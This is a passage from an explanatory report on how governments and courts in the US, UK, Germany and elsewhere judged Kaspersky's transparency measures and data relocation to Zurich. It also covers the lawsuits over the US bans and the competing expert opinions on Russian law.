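These figures count in the company's favour, but they are hard to interpret because Kaspersky combines rejections for "no data found" with rejections for failure to meet its legal requirements. Readers cannot tell how often it turned down the Russian police on principle and how often it did not have the data they wanted.

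Requests for user data later stopped. Kaspersky's *Law Enforcement and Government Requests, H1 2024* lists 61 requests, 47 of them from Russia, and none for user data. The company also reported no requests for user data in the following 18 months.

In the first half of 2026, Kaspersky received 64 requests from Brazil, France, India, Russia and South Korea, and approved all of them. It said that 63 concerned non-personal technical information but did not describe the other one. If that request was for user data, approving it would seem to contradict the company's policy. Kaspersky did not say in its summary which country made the request.

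Such reports depend on what the company knows and is free to disclose, so a secret order might never appear in them. They also would not show the scenario in the 2017 press reports, in which Russian hackers used Kaspersky's access without sending a request.

### A comparison with other vendors

In 2025 the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce, an Austrian business association, commissioned a study of 14 security products for businesses. MCI, a university of applied sciences in Innsbruck, conducted it with legal experts, and the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives did much of the technical work. The laboratory's co-founder, Peter Stelzhammer, is also the spokesman for the chamber's IT security group, so the client and the laboratory were not fully separate. AMTSO's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security 2025* (2025), an entry in a register of antivirus tests, lists 5 December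 as the publication date.

The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) found that all 14 vendors it reviewed, including Kaspersky, had a SOC 2 Type 2 audit and an ISO/IEC 27001 certification for their cloud or data services. Kaspersky stood out more for its regular reports on government requests, which only Cisco and Microsoft also published. Most vendors confirmed that they encrypted customers' stored data, but Kaspersky did not specify whether it did.

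Kaspersky has since advertised that it achieved the "highest score" and met or exceeded industry benchmarks in 57 of 60 categories. The study has no scores and, by design, no ranking. Kaspersky calculated the number itself and explains how in its *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper “Protection beyond detection”*. It counted itself as following industry norms in 39 categories and exceeding them in 18. Six of those 18 are types of data, such as a computer's serial number, that the researchers saw many other products send but not Kaspersky's.

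This evidence is limited because the researchers, who recorded the traffic between a test computer and each vendor's cloud, could not get past the encryption that some products used. They warned that the products might also have sent data that went unobserved.

Their observations of Kaspersky's product were nonetheless fairly reassuring. When it detected malicious files, it sent their names, locations, hashes and detection names, as most of the products did. The researchers did not see it upload the files themselves, although they saw three competitors do so. They did not find that Kaspersky's practices deviated from those of other vendors. A file's name and location can still be sensitive, particularly if they contain the code name of a secret project.

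The researchers could check what left a customer's computer, but once the data reached a vendor's data center, they could not tell whether the vendor shared it with others or sent it to another country. They therefore could not check whether Kaspersky's files stayed in Zurich.

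## How governments and courts judged the measures

Kaspersky announced the GTI while the Department of Homeland Security was still deciding whether to keep its September 2017 directive. In November the department's Jeanette Manfra told a House subcommittee that one part of the programme, the company's offer to open its source code, was not enough to alleviate the department's concerns, according to Technology Decisions' *No proof Kaspersky tools used to breach US fed systems*.

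Officials met Kaspersky and its lawyers on 29 November and discussed topics including "mitigation proposals". Acting Secretary Elaine Duke confirmed the directive without changes on 6 December. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), Duke had reasoned from the start that the risk existed whether or not anyone had already misused the software.

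Duke had also seen classified intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) put this material in a secret annex, but the department argued that the unclassified evidence alone justified the decision.

### The statutory ban and the lawsuits

Six days after Duke's decision, the President signed a defence spending law whose Section 1634 barred every part of the federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services from 1 October 2018. The ban covered the military and intelligence systems that the directive had left out, as well as Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. It had no expiry date and no way for the company to earn an exemption, so even a perfectly executed GTI could not have ended it unless Congress changed the law.

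Kaspersky had little federal revenue to lose from the bans. In September 2017, federal agencies held licences worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of the company's annual American sales. But the company said the bans were damaging its reputation, and it filed two lawsuits.

In the first lawsuit, in December 2017, Kaspersky argued that the directive rested on inadequate evidence and an unfair procedure. In the second, in February 2018, it argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws.

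The district court dismissed both suits on 30 May 2018, and the appeals court upheld the dismissals on 30 November. The judges held that Kaspersky had no standing to challenge the directive, because cancelling it would not help the company while section 1634 remained in force. They therefore did not decide whether the directive was justified.

The second suit turned on whether Congress had punished Kaspersky or protected its own computers. The main test was whether the burden on the company was so out of proportion to the stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretext. To make that case, Kaspersky listed "less burdensome alternatives" that Congress could have chosen:

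- **An expiry date.** The court replied that a temporary ban would protect federal computers less well.
- **Permission to use the products if Kaspersky stopped operating in Russia.** This would swap one heavy burden for another, so Congress's failure to choose it did not suggest a wish to punish.
- **A ban on hardware and software but not services.** The court did not discuss this separately. It held that each of the remaining proposals either protected the government too little or hardly helped the company.
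- **Debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor.** This would have stopped new contracts but left installed copies in place.

Kaspersky also argued that Congress should have written a general rule for any security company with servers or business in Russia. The court answered that Congress could reasonably treat Kaspersky as "in a class of its own", because the experts had warned about Kaspersky and not the other companies.

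These alternatives did not include code review or data relocation, and the court did not discuss the GTI. It asked only whether Congress had a genuine protective purpose, given what it had heard by late 2017, when Kaspersky had not yet opened a Transparency Center or promised to move any data. Tatel explained that the court used the congressional record to establish what Congress had been told, without deciding whether it was true.

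After losing its appeal, Kaspersky said it had never engaged in offensive cyber activities and that the court's decision "does not conclude otherwise", according to ITPro's *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*. The court did not find that Kaspersky had engaged in such activities, but it did not clear the company either.

### The dispute over Russian law

Homeland Security commissioned a report on Russian law from Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois. Maggs dated it 2 December 2017, four days before Duke's final decision, and Kaspersky complained that it had no chance to respond. The government replied that it had told the company in September about its concerns over Russian law and that Maggs had only added detail, according to Brunner (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS*.

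Kaspersky later commissioned its own opinion from Kaj Hober, a professor at Uppsala University who had practised and taught Russian law for decades. *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* examines the same three Russian laws as Maggs did. Hober signed it in January 2019, after the appeals court had ruled, so it played no part in the lawsuits.

| Question | Maggs | Hober |
|---|---|---|
| Must Kaspersky assist the FSB, Russia's security service? | Yes, including in intelligence work | Yes, if asked, within the limits of the law |
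| Can the FSB place officers inside the company? | Yes | Only if the head of the company agrees |
| Is Kaspersky an "organizer of dissemination of information on the Internet"? | Yes, so it must store data in Russia and give the authorities access and decryption keys | No, because it does not carry messages between internet users |
| Must it install FSB monitoring equipment? | Yes | The law on investigations mentions no such duty |

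The experts disagreed most sharply over whether Kaspersky was an "organizer", because organizers have much heavier duties than ordinary companies. On the question that matters most to a foreign customer, Kaspersky's own expert accepted that private companies must help the FSB when it makes a lawful request.

Hober stressed the limits on this duty. The FSB may ask only for what it needs for its legal tasks, and companies can appeal to prosecutors and courts. The clause on information gives the FSB a right to receive it without expressly obliging anyone to provide it. Maggs agreed that the FSB's powers had limits but thought the law was "very broadly written and interpreted". The safeguards Hober described would reassure a foreign customer only if Russian courts were willing to enforce them against the FSB.

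Maggs also argued that the FSB could intercept Kaspersky's traffic on Russian networks without a court order. Kaspersky conceded that the FSB might in theory intercept encrypted data. The Internet Governance Project (2018), a research group critical of the ban, pointed out that technical analysis could show whether American agencies' data actually crossed those networks. The later move to Zurich weakened this part of the government's case, because a file sent from Germany to Switzerland does not have to pass through Russia, though it still would if an analyst in Moscow opened it remotely.

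The Russian state can also press a company without using these laws. Homeland Security noted that Kaspersky needed licences and certificates from the FSB, which could make them conditional on cooperation. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, concluded that the Russian state can coerce any company in the country's cyber industry, or influence it with incentives and government contracts. If so, Kaspersky could have been right about the laws and still been vulnerable to pressure.

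The Internet Governance Project objected more broadly that the court record contained no evidence that Kaspersky had cooperated with the Russian government, and that other countries could use the same reasoning about software with privileged access to ban American products. The second point is partly right, since many governments can compel companies in their own countries to cooperate. The American case therefore depended on a judgement about Russia's intentions, and inspecting Kaspersky could not change that judgement.

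### The British search for "verifiable measures"

Britain initially took a different approach. On 1 December 2017, Ciaran Martin, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised government departments not to use Russian antivirus software on systems where Russian access to the information would endanger national security. He did not advise the general public to stop using Kaspersky.

Martin said that the NCSC was talking to Kaspersky about an independently verifiable framework, and in particular about "verifiable measures" to prevent the transfer of British data to the Russian state. This approach came closer than the American decisions to treating the problem as one that Kaspersky might solve. Moving the data to another country would not have been enough, since Kaspersky would also have had to prove that the Russian state could not obtain it from there.

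Martin promised to be open about the outcome, but the NCSC does not appear to have published one. It also does not appear to have said publicly that the Zurich move, or any other part of the GTI, met its demand.

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the NCSC revised its advice, saying that the risk had "materially changed", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Considers Imposing Sanctions on Kaspersky Labs*. It warned that Russian companies already had a legal duty to assist the FSB and that "the pressure to do so may increase in a time of war."

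The NCSC asked public bodies, critical infrastructure operators, organisations supporting Ukraine and other likely targets to reconsider their use of Russian technology. It had no evidence that Russia intended to use commercial products against British interests, and it still considered Kaspersky safe for most home users. The NCSC issued the new advice in response to the war and did not assess the GTI in it.

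### The US Commerce Department's determination

The US Commerce Department examined Kaspersky's proposed safeguards more fully than any other American body had. The review began after the Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. The Commerce Department demanded documents from Kaspersky, met the company twice in 2022, and sent it a provisional decision in October 2023. In January 2024 Kaspersky replied with objections and proposed changes meant to reduce the risk enough to avoid a ban.

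The US Department of Commerce rejected all the measures and signed its final decision on 14 June 2024. It barred Kaspersky from making new sales of antivirus and cybersecurity products to Americans starting 20 July, and from supplying updates or running the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN) in the United States starting 29 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three grounds for the decision.

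Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia, a Russian company owns the intellectual property, and Eugene Kaspersky, the majority owner, lives in Russia. The US Commerce Department concluded that the company must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. It added that Kaspersky had not disputed this obligation during the investigation, which fits with Hober's opinion.

Kaspersky offered two measures that broadly involved changing its American operations and staff. The US Commerce Department replied that these would not cut the American business's ties to the rest of the company, and that employees abroad, including in Russia, could still reach the systems over a network.

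Kaspersky can make daily changes to the indicators that determine which suspicious files Kaspersky Security Network collects. The US Commerce Department feared that Russia could use these indicators, together with the antivirus's kernel-level access, to search for information about Americans. It also said that the company could alter the software on a customer's device to send data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Storing files in Zurich would not prevent such a change.

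Kaspersky answered that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated statistics or data that did not identify anyone. Commerce rejected this for three reasons. The company's leaders could change its internal data policies at will, its engineers could get around those policies by building flaws into the code, and its licence agreement allowed it to collect device identifiers and locations that might reveal who a user was.

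Kaspersky also proposed several technical and operational measures. Commerce said these did not adequately address flaws that might enter the code during software design, which mostly took place outside the United States. It also found that none of the measures was "completely effective", which is a severe standard because no security measure removes every risk. The objection about design was more specific, and an American data center would not have resolved it.

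Russia might use Kaspersky's software to install malware, or have the company delay an update that would detect it. Kaspersky pointed to its existing safeguards against malicious code and offered more. Commerce replied that Kaspersky could help attackers without putting malware in its own product, by telling Russian hackers which devices ran vulnerable software so they could break in another way.

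The additional measures also did not address deliberately withheld updates or other abuses of the program's kernel-level access. Withheld updates resemble Lin's problem of the missing signature, which a reviewer in a Transparency Center could not resolve either.

The Commerce Department's determination mentions the GTI only in a footnote, as the source for the fact that Kaspersky processed North American users' threat data on Swiss servers. Kaspersky had promoted this storage arrangement as a safeguard, but the department used it to help show that the transactions involved a foreign interest and so fell under the rules that allowed it to ban Kaspersky.

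Commerce discussed each proposal in Appendix A, which is confidential because it contains business information. The public can read an outline of the reasons for rejection but not the full proposals, so it cannot check whether Commerce overlooked a workable safeguard or how closely the proposals resembled the GTI.

Kaspersky responded that it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify the security of its products. It said that Commerce had based its decision on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns instead of a full evaluation of those products. The department did rely on Russia's status as a "foreign adversary", and a similar company based in an allied country would not have faced this process. But the department's objections about remote access and withheld updates were technical. An outside verifier might have addressed some of them, depending on what it could inspect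 and whether it could block an update or a data transfer.

Commerce did not accuse Kaspersky of having already handed data to Russia, but US intelligence officials did make such an allegation. *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), a one-page summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, alleged that former Russian intelligence officers at the company shared identifying client data with serving officers. The summary gives no evidence, and Kaspersky has consistently denied helping any government to spy.

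### Decisions elsewhere

The clearest example of a court weighing the safeguards comes from Germany. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said in October 2017 that it had no evidence against Kaspersky and planned no warning. On 15 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, it advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. Kaspersky asked the administrative court in Cologne to stop the warning, citing its security measures.

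The court refused on 1 April. It held that programmers in Russia might be able to access European users' data in the Swiss data centers. It also considered permanent monitoring of the source code and updates practically impossible, because the code was too complex and the updates too frequent. It doubted that the Russian state would respect legal limits on its power over Kaspersky, and noted that the state could quickly pass new laws. A higher court in Münster upheld the decision later that month.

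The judges decided that the BSI could lawfully warn about the risk despite the measures. They did not find that Kaspersky had misused its software. Because the proceedings were urgent, they did not conduct their own technical investigation.

Most other public bodies acted, or chose not to act, without publicly assessing the programme:

| Public body | Position | GTI assessed in its published reasons? |
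|---|---|---|
| Dutch government, May 2018 | Phased out Kaspersky antivirus in central government as a precaution; knew of no misuse in the Netherlands | No; it acted the day before Kaspersky announced the Zurich move |
| European Parliament, June 2018 | Passed a non-binding resolution that named Kaspersky as an example of "malicious" software to ban | No |
| European Commission, April 2019 | Said it had no evidence of problems with Kaspersky's products | No |
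| Switzerland, March 2022 | Issued no warning like Germany's | No |
| Canada, October 2023 | Banned Kaspersky from government mobile devices; had no evidence that government information had been compromised | No |
| Australia, February 2025 | Ordered government bodies to remove Kaspersky products by 1 April 2025 | No |

The Commission's statement that it had no evidence of misuse helped Kaspersky counter the Parliament's description of its software as "malicious", for which the Parliament had offered no proof, but it did not show that the safeguards worked. Switzerland hosted the data, but its position was not an endorsement either. No government appears to have publicly accepted the GTI as sufficient or lifted a ban because of it.
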